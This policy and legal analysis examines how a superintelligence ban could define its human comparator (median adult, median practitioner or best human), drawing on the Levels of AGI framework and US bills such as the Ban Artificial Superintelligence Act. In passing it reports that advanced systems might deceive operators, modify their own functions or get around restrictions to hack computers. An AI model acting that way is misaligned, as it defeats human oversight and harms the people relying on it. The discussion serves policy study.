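# Median-human baselines and the line between AGI and superintelligence in law

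## What a superintelligence ban prohibits and why it needs a human comparator

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that far surpasses humans across virtually all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs about as well as a human across most cognitive tasks. Both terms developed in forecasts and philosophical arguments, where a rough meaning was good enough. Campaigners and some legislators now want to ban superintelligence by law, and a ban needs a threshold that a regulator or court can identify.

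In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a prominent call for such a ban, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories include the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted five Nobel laureates and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. By late July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō collected for the same petition.

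The one-sentence demand calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would stay in force until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. Neither condition identifies what the ban covers. That description is in an introductory paragraph labelled "Context", where the institute writes that many AI companies say they want to build superintelligence that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The same paragraph lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties to human extinction.

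A statute banning superintelligence should define the term in its operative text, not just in a preamble as a petition can, because people's legal duties depend on what the word covers. Bills such as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act therefore have to supply their own definition. Superintelligence is harder to define than most things laws prohibit. A law against a chemical weapon can name the molecule, but superintelligence has no agreed design. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he deliberately left open whether it would run on one computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. The law therefore has to define superintelligence by comparison with people, and it must specify which people to make clear what it bans.

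### Good, Bostrom and the best human minds

The classic definitions of superintelligence set a very high standard for comparison. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He chose the cleverest person as the comparator because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. Such a machine could therefore design better machines, which could design better ones again, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. His argument depends on this high standard, because the typical adult can't design a computer and a machine that only equalled that ability would contribute very little.

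Bostrom's 1998 definition is just as explicit. It requires a superintelligence to be "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every area, and its examples range from social skills to creativity in science. He meant individual brains. Companies and the scientific community do not count under his definition, partly because they do much worse than one person in many fields (his example is holding a conversation in real time).

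The version people usually quote, from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), is looser. It requires a superintelligence to exceed human "cognitive performance" by a wide margin in nearly every domain that matters, without specifying which humans. Another passage of the book does specify them. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, a lecture mostly hostile to Bostrom, quotes him as describing intellects that "greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains". Bostrom's comparator in 2014 was therefore still the best humans, but a drafter who copied only the famous sentence into a bill would omit it. Some later writers set the bar above any individual. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, require a superintelligence to outperform large groups of human experts.

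The comparator is easily lost in paraphrase. Bloomberg's report on the Statement described superintelligence as AI "vastly more capable than humans", without the word "all". An earlier example goes further. The summary at the head of Baum and Villasenor's *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence?* (2023) explained AGI as "a superintelligent AI recognizable from science fiction", which merges the two concepts. Such loose wording does little harm in a commentary, but in a definitions clause it would determine which laboratories have to stop work.

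### The four parts of a definition

Every definition of this type combines four choices. The *reference population* is the group the comparator comes from, such as all adults or all practising lawyers. The *percentile* is the comparator's position in that group. The 50th percentile is the median, the score that half of the group reaches or exceeds, while "the best" or "all humans" means the very top. *Breadth* is the share of tasks on which the AI has to reach the comparator's level, and *margin* is whether matching that level is enough or the AI must clearly exceed it.

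| Definition | Reference population | Percentile | Breadth | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | "any man" | the top ("however clever") | all intellectual activities | "far surpass" |
| Bostrom, 1998 | human brains | the top ("the best") | "practically every field" | "much smarter" |
| Bostrom's book, 2014, famous sentence | humans | unstated | "virtually all domains of interest" | "greatly exceeds" |
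| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | humans | the top ("all") | "essentially all cognitive tasks" | "significantly outperform" |

Let *s*(*t*) be the AI's score on task *t*, and let *q*(*t*) be the score at the chosen percentile of the chosen population. The system meets the trigger for the prohibition if *s*(*t*) ≥ *q*(*t*) + *m* on at least a share *b* of all tasks, where *m* is the margin and *b* the breadth. Because the comparison runs task by task, the comparator is usually a composite of different people. For example, a system that has to beat "all humans" at chess, contract law and comforting the bereaved is compared with a different person on each, since nobody is the best in the world at all three.

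*Superintelligent*, an AI Alignment Forum encyclopedia entry by Eliezer Yudkowsky last updated in 2016, separates percentile from margin, which are easy to confuse. It calls a machine "par-human" in a domain if it does about as well as most people, "weakly superhuman" if it beats all humans most of the time, and "strongly superhuman" if it beats all humans by a significant margin. The last two categories both compare the machine with the best human, but differ in how reliably and by how much it wins.

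Yudkowsky's entry also shows why careful definitions say "virtually all" tasks and not "all". Perfect play in logical tic-tac-toe forces a draw, so no machine can outperform a competent person at it. Yudkowsky therefore counts optimal play as well. Without this allowance, a statute that required a machine to clearly outperform people on every cognitive task would never apply to any system.

Now take one sentence of sample statute:

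> No person may develop an AI system that significantly outperforms the best-performing adult on at least 95 percent of cognitive tasks.

As written, the sentence covers roughly what the Statement describes. Replacing "best-performing" with "median" would lower the threshold from the top of the human range to somewhere above the middle. The ban would then cover a system that reads, calculates and plans clearly better than half of all adults, even if any competent accountant, translator or chemist still outperforms it in their own field.

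The other parts of the definition also affect when the ban applies. If "matches" replaces "significantly outperforms", the ban applies once the AI equals the best human, instead of only after it exceeds that human by a significant margin. If the drafter lowers the required share of tasks from 95 percent to 50, the ban can cover a system that is far above humans on some tasks and far below them on others. Such a system might outperform humans at mathematics and programming but be unable to run a small office for a week.

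The effect of changing the reference population depends on the percentile. If a definition is pegged to the best humans, replacing "adult" with "licensed professional in the relevant field" changes very little where a licensed profession exists, because the adult who is best at reading X-rays is almost certainly a radiologist already. If the definition is pegged to the median, the same change raises the threshold sharply, because the median adult has never learned to read an X-ray and the median radiologist reads them every working day. A median-based definition therefore has to specify its population precisely, while one based on the best humans can leave it vague.

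### Where AGI and superintelligence sit on the "Levels of AGI"

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind, is the most explicit attempt to put percentiles on these concepts. It rates AI systems on two axes, performance and generality. Performance has five levels above "No AI". Generality is either narrow, covering a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, or general, covering a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

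| Level | Performance threshold | Example of a narrow system | Name for a general system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | Emerging AGI |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | voice assistants such as Siri | Competent AGI |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | the writing checker Grammarly | Expert AGI |
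| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | the chess computer Deep Blue | Exceptional AGI |
| 5, Superhuman | outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | Artificial superintelligence |

Morris and colleagues judge that "Competent AGI" is probably the best match for many existing definitions of AGI. On their scale, AGI in the usual sense therefore sits at the median, and superintelligence sits three levels higher, past the 90th and 99th percentiles. OpenAI's charter sets a higher bar for AGI, which must be highly autonomous and outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues place that definition at Level 4. Level 5 is slightly easier to reach than superintelligence as Good or the Statement defines it, because the AI must outperform every human but not by any particular margin.

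The levels matter for a ban because Morris and colleagues associate them with different dangers. They expect concerns about existential risk to arise mostly at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels, where a system might deceive its operators. Below the Expert level, they think the risks probably come more from people misusing the AI or causing accidents with it. But they add that Competent AGI "may precipitate rapid societal change once achieved".

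The percentiles count only adults who have the skill in question. For English writing, that means adults who are literate and fluent in English. The "50th percentile" on this scale is therefore the median practitioner of each task, who may be far better at it than the median adult. Level 5 drops the qualifier "skilled", but this makes no difference, for the reason given in the X-ray example.

These levels of AGI are least well defined on breadth. Morris and colleagues say a Competent AGI must reach its percentile on "most cognitive tasks", but they decline to list the tasks or fix the share. They think the pass mark on a future benchmark will be a very high percentage, though probably not 100, because individual people are also uneven and still count as generally intelligent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises an objection from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who argue that generality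 should not be a simple choice between narrow and general, and propose five grades of it. A legislature that adopted these levels would have to decide for itself which tasks count and how many of them a system must pass.

A statute that adopted the framework would also have to specify who may change its levels later. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, credits the framework with making generality explicit but finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified further and that no set procedure governs revisions. Choosing the benchmarks and certifying the results also remain tied to the institution that wrote the framework. That is normal for a research paper, but in a statute it would give a company that develops frontier AI influence over the definition of what it may not develop.

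The September 2025 version of the framework renames Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" and keeps the percentiles. A larger change came in March 2026, in a follow-up that Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg co-wrote. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) proposes testing AI systems on ten cognitive faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and reporting what percentage of a human sample each system outperforms. The sample is now a demographically representative group of adults with at least an upper secondary education, rather than the set of people who have the particular skill.

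Within three years, overlapping teams at one company applied the same percentile to two different populations. The median was the threshold for Competent AGI in 2023, and in 2026 Burnell and colleagues treated performance below it as a significant cognitive weakness. A drafter looking for a human benchmark would find the median attractive too, since it is far easier to estimate from a sample than the performance of the best person alive. But Good, Bostrom and the Future of Life Institute all wrote with the best humans in mind. What would a superintelligence ban prohibit if it used the median person instead?

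## Why a median comparator puts the trigger at human-level AI

A superintelligence ban that used the median person would apply at roughly the point where many researchers place AGI. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The ban applies once an AI outperforms the comparator on most cognitive tasks.
2. The comparator is the median adult or the median worker.
3. Leading definitions of AGI describe an AI at that same point.

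If all three premises are true, the ban applies at AGI. Premise 2 only states what the legislature chose, so the argument depends on premises 1 and 3 and on what "median" means.

### "Most tasks" and "significantly outperforms"

Premise 1 sets a lower bar than the Future of Life Institute's Statement, which describes AI that can "significantly outperform" humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. If a drafter keeps both phrases and changes only the comparator, to the median human, how capable an AI must be to meet the trigger depends on the margin that "significantly" requires. If human scores follow a normal curve, an AI must reach the 84th percentile to beat the median by one standard deviation and the 98th to beat it by two. The two-deviation margin is harder to meet than a 90th-percentile comparator with no margin.

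A large margin can therefore undo much of the effect of a low comparator. But a court might read "significantly" as statisticians do, to mean a difference too consistent to be explained by chance. A system that reliably performs at the 52nd percentile would pass that test, given enough questions.

The meaning of "most" depends on which tasks the drafter counts. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes this a general objection to human-level definitions. It argues that people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools that "human" is not a fixed reference point, and that researchers have no agreed set of tasks or method for combining abilities. It concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and can't support a theoretical definition of AGI.

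This is a bigger problem for a theory than for a statute, because a legislature can enact a task list without claiming that it is the only correct one. But the choice of list can still decide whether an AI qualifies. Morris and colleagues want tasks with real-world social, economic or artistic value, as *Defining AI Agents* explains, but an enormous number of tasks fit that description. An AI that beats the median on every language task and no planning task would pass "most" of a list with 60 language tasks and 40 planning tasks, but would fail if those numbers were reversed.

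The example is plausible. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated the abilities of several AI systems on eight dimensions. Language and semantic memory (knowledge of facts and meanings) were among the strongest, and action planning was among the weakest. The order was similar across systems, so a list weighted towards language would trigger the ban earlier for all of them.

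### Where definitions of AGI place the human

The closest match to premise 3 comes from Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI*, in which Genewein and colleagues define AGI as a system at "median human-level on most 'cognitive' tasks". This is the trigger that premises 1 and 2 describe, except that they require a system to exceed the median rather than match it.

Their bar for superintelligence is far higher. An ASI must exceed what large groups of human experts can achieve on virtually all tasks. Their example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. The ASI would have to outperform them reliably and finish perhaps ten times faster. A ban with a median comparator would apply long before any system could do this.

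The 2010 cut-off keeps the threshold from moving as better tools and education make people more capable. Without such a limit, humans could in the extreme case match an ASI on any task by building one and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues therefore tie AGI to the median individual performance of today's humans. If a law said "the median adult" without a date, or without saying which tools the adult may use, its threshold would rise as adults came to rely on AI.

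Genewein and colleagues also consider a system between their two definitions, one that performs at expert level across a broad set of tasks but not above it. They think it would "arguably also constitute a form of artificial superintelligence". A legislature that banned such a system as "superintelligence" would have some support from the research literature, but much less if the system only matched the typical adult.

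Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also defines AGI by the median. New York Magazine's profile *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* (25 September 2023) quotes him as calling it "the equivalent of a median human that you could hire as a co-worker". He had used the idea by January 2023, when the commentator Daniel Miessler criticised the definition.

Altman sets a much higher bar for superintelligence. Fortune (2025) reported his view that AI will start to deserve the word when it makes scientific discoveries "that humans cannot make on their own". OpenAI's *Our principles* also separates the two terms, using "AGI" in the company's mission to ensure that AGI benefits everyone and "superintelligence" in its warning about a handful of companies holding power.

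OpenAI's official definitions of AGI are less specific than Altman's. Its Charter describes systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the phrase "generally smarter than humans", but neither specifies a percentile. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) observes that such definitions could refer to the best human at each task, a randomly selected human or an average one.

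Comparing an AI with a random human again amounts to comparing it with the median human, because an AI that beats a randomly chosen adult more often than not outscores more than half of adults. If "humans" means the best human at each task, the Charter's AGI is close to superintelligence, at least for paid work. Morris and colleagues placed the Charter's definition near that end of the range, at the 99th percentile.

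OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly replaced the human comparator with an amount of money when a contract depended on the definition of AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) cites reporting from December 2024 that the two companies had agreed that OpenAI achieves AGI only when it develops systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. Fletcher and Khan point out that it's still unclear what it means for an AI to "generate" a profit. They also suggest that a contractual threshold can reward delay and vagueness about what a system can do. A statutory ban would give developers an even stronger reason to argue that they haven't reached the threshold.

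Other definitions put AGI well above the median. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, quoted by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, define it as the point where an AI can perform every human cognitive skill better than the smartest humans. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats AGI as a set of thresholds, including "top human-expert dominating AI", which must match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) distinguishes "weak" AGI, which performs tasks at the average human level and sometimes exceeds it, from "full" AGI, which performs roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level.

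The philosopher David Chalmers distinguished three levels of machine intelligence in 2010, in a scheme that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also reproduce. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A median comparator corresponds to the lowest level, "AI".

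Premise 3 is therefore true of an important group of definitions, but not all of them. Even under the exceptions, a median-based ban would cover more than superintelligence. If AGI has to beat the smartest humans, a median trigger applies before AGI, and the gap between the ban and superintelligence is no smaller.

Under the definitions above, the median trigger comes at AGI or earlier. It could come later only if "AGI" included systems below the human median. Some people do use the term that loosely. Fletcher and Khan describe a claim in the litigation between Elon Musk and OpenAI that GPT-4 and its immediate successors were already a form of AGI.

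### Three readings of "median"

The phrase "median human" has at least three meanings, and they can give very different thresholds.

| Reading | The comparator on a given task |
|---|---|
| Task median | the score that half of all adults reach on that task |
| Median person | one adult whose overall ability is in the middle of the population |
| Median practitioner | the middle performer among people who do that task |

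In a country where few people know Portuguese, the task median for translating a Portuguese contract into English is close to zero, so an AI that got a few clauses right would pass. The median person probably can't translate the contract either, but they will have other strengths, perhaps bookkeeping or an excellent memory for faces, and will score above the task median on those tasks. If the comparator is the median practitioner, the AI would have to match a working translator on the whole contract.

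The task median is just as low for most specialist work, such as reading X-rays. Under the task-median reading, adding hundreds of professional tasks to the list would make a ban easier to trigger, even if the drafter meant to make it harder, because the AI could pass most of them with beginner's skills.

All three readings appear in the definition by Genewein and colleagues. They write that an AGI is "roughly as intelligent as a single human", which suggests the median person. They then specify the median level on most tasks, which suggests the task median. They also equate AGI with "Competent AGI" on the ladder by Morris and colleagues, which uses skilled adults, and therefore practitioners, as the comparator. They deliberately leave the choice of human open. Their subject is the path from AGI to ASI, and they think of intelligence as a continuum on which the exact position of either threshold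 matters little. The drafter of a ban can't leave the choice open, because a ban makes conduct illegal at the threshold.

Altman's phrase combines the median person with the practitioner, but a "median human" and someone "you could hire as a co-worker" are often different people. Miessler raised this objection in *OpenAI's Purpose is to Build AGI, and What That Means*. According to Miessler, Altman had said he meant a person of median IQ, which is 100 by construction. Miessler thought that a solid programmer, lawyer or scientist needs more, perhaps 120. That figure is a guess. On the usual scale, with a standard deviation of 15, an IQ of 120 is at about the 91st percentile of the population.

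Miessler thought the important part of Altman's definition was the ability to learn, which would let an employer train this co-worker to do anything. His examples include writing code, giving lectures and designing systems. The comparator would then be a median person after training, who is much closer to a practitioner than to today's typical adult. Legislators who wanted this meaning would have to state how much training to assume.

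A test favoured by Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann, which Fletcher and Khan describe, also suggests comparing AI with practitioners. An AI passes his "Economic Turing Test" for a job if an employer gives it the work and then hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann would say that "transformative AI", the term he prefers to AGI, has arrived when AI can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money. Employers choose among people who can do the job, so the AI has to compete with them rather than with the general public.

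Reading "median" as the median practitioner makes the argument's conclusion less striking. No human matches the median radiologist, the median translator and the median structural engineer at once, and each of them is an expert by ordinary standards. An AI that matched them all would count as AGI under the "Competent" label that Genewein and colleagues adopt, but it would also come close to the expert-level system that they say is arguably a superintelligence. A ban based on the median practitioner would therefore still apply at AGI in their terms, but to a system far more capable than the typical adult.

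### Passing most medians is ordinary, and passing all of them is rare

The task median and the median person's performance also differ on tasks that everyone can do. A person of median overall ability beats the task median on about half of tasks and falls short on the rest.

Suppose a statute lists 20 abilities. An adult chosen at random has a one-in-two chance of being above the median on any one of them. If the abilities were independent, the chance of passing by being above the median on all 20 would be (1/2)^20, or about one in a million.

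Human abilities aren't independent, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A simple model can include this. Let every pair of the 20 abilities have a correlation of 0.5, and let the scores be jointly normal. Each score is then an equal mixture of a general ability, which affects all 20, and a component specific to that ability:

*X*ᵢ = (*G* + *Z*ᵢ) / √2

Here *G* is general ability, *Z*ᵢ is the specific component, and all of them are independent standard normal variables. The median of *X*ᵢ is zero, so a person passes it when *Z*ᵢ is greater than −*G*. For someone at percentile *p* of general ability (written as a fraction), the probability of this is exactly *p*. The probability of passing all *N* medians is therefore *p*^*N*. In the whole population, *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the share of people who pass them all is the average of *p*^*N*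 over that range:

∫₀¹ *p*^*N* d*p* = 1 / (*N* + 1)

With 20 abilities this is 1 in 21, or just under 5 percent of adults. The same model gives the share who would pass if the statute required fewer than all 20:

| Abilities on which the person must be above the median | Share of adults who pass, if abilities are independent | Share who pass, if every pair correlates at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| at least 11 of 20 | 41% | 48% |
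| at least 15 of 20 | 2.1% | 29% |
| at least 18 of 20 | 0.02% | 14% |
| all 20 | 0.0001% | 4.8% |

The correlation of 0.5 is an illustration, and some pairs of real abilities correlate more strongly than others. But in both columns, close to half of adults are above the median on most abilities, so a law that uses the word "most" only requires an AI to do what those adults already do.

Few people would meet a legal standard that requires matching the median on "all" abilities. In the correlated model, a person has an even chance of passing all 20 medians when *p*^20 equals one half, which occurs at about the 97th percentile of general ability. Someone at the median of general ability has only a one-in-a-million chance. Longer lists are harder to pass, and with 100 abilities and the same correlation, 1 adult in 101 would succeed.

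In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that humans are not general intelligences, so researchers are wrong to use "human-level AI" and "AGI" interchangeably. Even if one doesn't accept his whole claim, an AI can match a typical human without having every ability found among typical humans.

Passing a test that very few people pass does not require superhuman performance, however. A person at the 55th percentile on all 20 abilities would pass, but any specialist would still beat them in the specialist's own field. People rarely exceed every median because their abilities are uneven, and a machine could do it by being slightly above average in each ability. That machine would be remarkably general, but not superintelligent in Good's or Bostrom's sense.

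On the median-person reading, the median person is still better than most people at some things, and an AI that has to outperform that person on nearly every task must beat them at most of those things too. In the correlated model, an AI that was equally good at everything would need to be at about the 82nd percentile on every task to beat a given median person on 90 percent of them. To beat the same person on just over half of tasks, it would only need to be slightly above the 50th. So "outperforms the median person on virtually all tasks" is a higher bar than it sounds, though still far below the best humans.

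### What if the AI's abilities are uneven?

Current AI systems have a jagged profile, far above humans on some tasks and below them on others. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) found that the systems of that year had a highly uneven cognitive profile. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a field experiment in which AI greatly improved management consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar.

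A serious objection to this argument is that an AI reaches the median on every task only when its weakest abilities do, and by then its strongest will be far ahead. The first system to reach the median on every task would therefore be superhuman on many of them. Genewein and colleagues also expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks, and they consider current models already superhuman in many respects, though not yet general enough.

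The more uneven the system is, the further ahead its strong abilities would be. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI's results across tasks are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, measured in human standard deviations from the human median. When the AI is above the median on just over half of tasks, it outperforms 99.9 percent of adults on about 6 percent of tasks. That share rises to 24 percent when the AI is above the median on 80 percent of tasks, and to 54 percent when it is above the median on 95 percent.

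If the ban applies at "most tasks", the objection does not change the conclusion. The system that triggers the ban is AGI as Genewein and colleagues define it, with some superhuman abilities and a great many below the typical adult's, and it is far from meeting their bar for ASI. The objection does refute the idea that such a ban would stop only machines of average ability. "Median" describes the threshold, and a system that crosses it may have skills that no human has, even without counting its speed or the ability to copy it. Anyone who argues that a median trigger is absurdly low has to account for those skills.

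The objection changes the conclusion if the ban applies at "virtually all tasks", because the trigger then comes after AGI as *From AGI to ASI* defines it, which requires only most tasks. The trigger still comes before superintelligence, since an AI that outperforms 99.9 percent of adults on half of tasks falls well short of outperforming everyone on virtually all of them. The time between AGI and the trigger depends on how quickly the system's weakest abilities improve.

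This version of the ban could also miss systems that a legislature might most want to stop. In the same illustration, an AI is above the median on 90 percent of tasks and outperforms 99.9 percent of adults on about 40 percent of tasks, which might include programming, chemistry and persuasion. If the ban applies only to systems above the median on at least 95 percent of tasks, the developer can lawfully continue because the AI is worse than the typical adult at, say, keeping track of objects and planning physical actions.

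A drafter could close this gap by using an average score across all tasks, so that great strength in chemistry makes up for weakness in planning. But an average would hide the local failures that *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* describes, where a system performs very well overall and is still unreliable on particular problems. It would also lower the trigger again, because the AI's average in the illustration passes the human median while half of its abilities are still below that median. This is about where the ban would have applied if the statute had said "most tasks".

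## What bills say when they compare AI with "human" performance

The main US bills that define AGI or superintelligence compare AI with "human" performance without specifying whether that means a typical adult, an expert or the best human. Whoever applies the law would have to decide. In the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, whose penalties include up to 20 years in prison, that decision could determine whether the ban begins at AGI or well above it.

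### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Act on 3 September 2026. They introduced it on 23 September, when it did not yet have a number, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). By 19 November it was S. 5493, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) criticises that text. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), described the bill as unlikely to pass. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

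The sponsors' wording changed between the two September dates and varied even on the first day. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar released with the announcement, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". A press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, referred instead to systems that "surpass human intelligence". Sanders also posted about the bill on X, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* quoted his description of superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human".

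The sponsors' release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, uses "exceeds" instead of "match or exceed" and "most domains" instead of "a broad range". The bill's own definition is very similar. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) summarises it as a system that beats human cognitive performance in "most domains or tasks".

| Document | How the AI must compare with humans | Breadth |
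|---|---|---|
| Summary, 3 September | "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" | "a broad range of domains or tasks" |
| Press release, 3 September | "surpass human intelligence" | not stated |
| Sanders on X, 3 September | "smarter than any human" | not stated |
| Press release, 23 September | "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities" | "most domains" |
| Bill as introduced, in Stan's summary | beats human cognitive performance | "most domains or tasks" |

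The bill also covers any AI that is able to destroy or disempower humanity, however it compares with people on other tasks.

"Exceeds" is usually only slightly stricter than "match or exceed". If an AI and its human comparator both score 80 out of 100, the AI meets the "match or exceed" test in the summary but needs one more point to meet the "exceeds" test in the later release. Neither test requires a margin such as Bostrom's "much smarter".

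The change matters more on tasks where people already get perfect scores, because an AI can match those but can't exceed them. Suppose a regulator tests an AI on 100 tasks, and the human comparator is perfect on 30 of them. To exceed the human on most of the 100, the AI has to outscore the human on at least 51 of the other 70, or 73 percent. The effect is larger if "human" means the best human, who has perfect scores on more tasks than the typical adult.

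Replacing "a broad range" with "most" raises the threshold further. Suppose an AI equals people on 40 tasks from a list of 200, and those 40 include work in law, medicine, programming and translation. That is arguably a broad range, but it is a fifth of the list, and "most" requires more than half. With "most", someone also has to write the list, because nobody can calculate a share without a total.

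The phrase "domains or tasks" appears to let a prosecutor count either one. Suppose a regulator divides cognitive work into ten domains, four with 100 tasks each and six with 10 each, for a total of 460 tasks. An AI that beats humans on every task in three of the large domains wins 65 percent of tasks but only 3 of 10 domains. An AI that beats them on every task in the six small domains wins a majority of domains but only 13 percent of tasks. If either count is enough, the ban covers both systems. The press release of 23 September mentions only domains, and a ban worded that way would cover only the second AI.

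The summary of 3 September also extended the ban to AI that "can easily be modified" to reach the human level. Under this wording, a developer could not avoid the ban by holding back the last round of training or by releasing a weakened copy. The ban would also have applied earlier, before a system reached the human level. But "easily" has no obvious measure, and it might mean easy for the laboratory that built the model or easy for anyone who can download it. The release of 23 September omits the phrase.

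### Does the definition cover AGI?

Roll Call describes superintelligence as theoretical AI that surpasses AGI, which is itself theoretical and "could equal human reasoning". By that description, the summary defines AGI, because an AI only has to match humans to fit the summary's wording. The wording may also cover systems below AGI, because "a broad range" of tasks can be fewer than the "most" tasks that Genewein and colleagues require.

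OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on the day of the announcement, and Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, the definition in the summary probably covered a product that OpenAI was already releasing to customers.

The changes of 23 September only partly address this objection. If "human" means the typical adult, the ban now applies once an AI slightly exceeds the median on just over half of tasks or domains. Such an AI is still AGI under Genewein and colleagues' definition. The ban's threshold is well above AGI only if "human" means somebody far more capable than the typical adult.

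Sanders's own description on X avoids this problem, because a mind "smarter than any human" has to beat the best human as well as the typical one. He added that it would be "capable of operating independently beyond our control", so a system that only answers questions might not qualify, however clever it is. His description is close to the one in the Future of Life Institute's Statement. But the sponsors' published definitions include neither the word "any" nor the requirement of independence.

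### Precursor characteristics

The bill also bans some AI systems without comparing them with people. Del Schlangen writes in Reason that it bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The bill defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others, according to Roll Call, include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions.

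Schlangen argues that these provisions would outlaw the AI that leading laboratories already develop, and cites the sponsors' words as evidence. In their release of 23 September, Sanders and Casar wrote that AI models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and can "automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the list.

Schlangen also cites a November 2026 estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Schlangen accepts that people could debate whether a doubling "greatly" accelerates research, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

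This is a strong argument against the sponsors' claim to be targeting future systems, but it is less certain to succeed in court. The listed trait concerns the *process* of AI research and development. If a model writes code and runs experiments while people choose the projects and judge the results, a defendant could reply that it has automated only parts of that process. The sponsors' press release would not settle the matter, since they wrote it to win support and not to define "automate".

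If Schlangen is right, the choice between the typical adult and the best human matters less than it seems, because a developer would break the law before its AI reached either level. The choice could still matter, though, because a court might treat the six traits as examples and apply the ban to other characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. What that phrase covers would then depend on where superintelligence begins. If it begins just above the typical adult, an ordinary improvement in memory or planning could lead to it.

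In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Such a ban would not need to compare AI with humans, but it would need to define recursive self-improvement. Casar had told reporters in September that the Act targets recursive self-improvement, as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported. According to Schlangen, the term appears in the Act only once and the sponsors never define it.

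### The same comparison for AGI and for superintelligence

In two earlier Senate bills, the phrase "match or exceed human" barely distinguishes AGI from superintelligence. S. 2604, from 2025, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. S. 2938, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the same year, defines superintelligence with nearly the same comparison.

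Hawley and Blumenthal separate the two concepts by requiring that a superintelligence under S. 2938 also be able to operate autonomously and have the potential to modify itself. A chatbot could match the typical adult on most tasks but only respond to questions and have no potential to change its own code. If "human" means the typical adult, this chatbot is AGI under S. 2604 and superintelligence under the Sanders and Casar summary, but it is not superintelligence under S. 2938.

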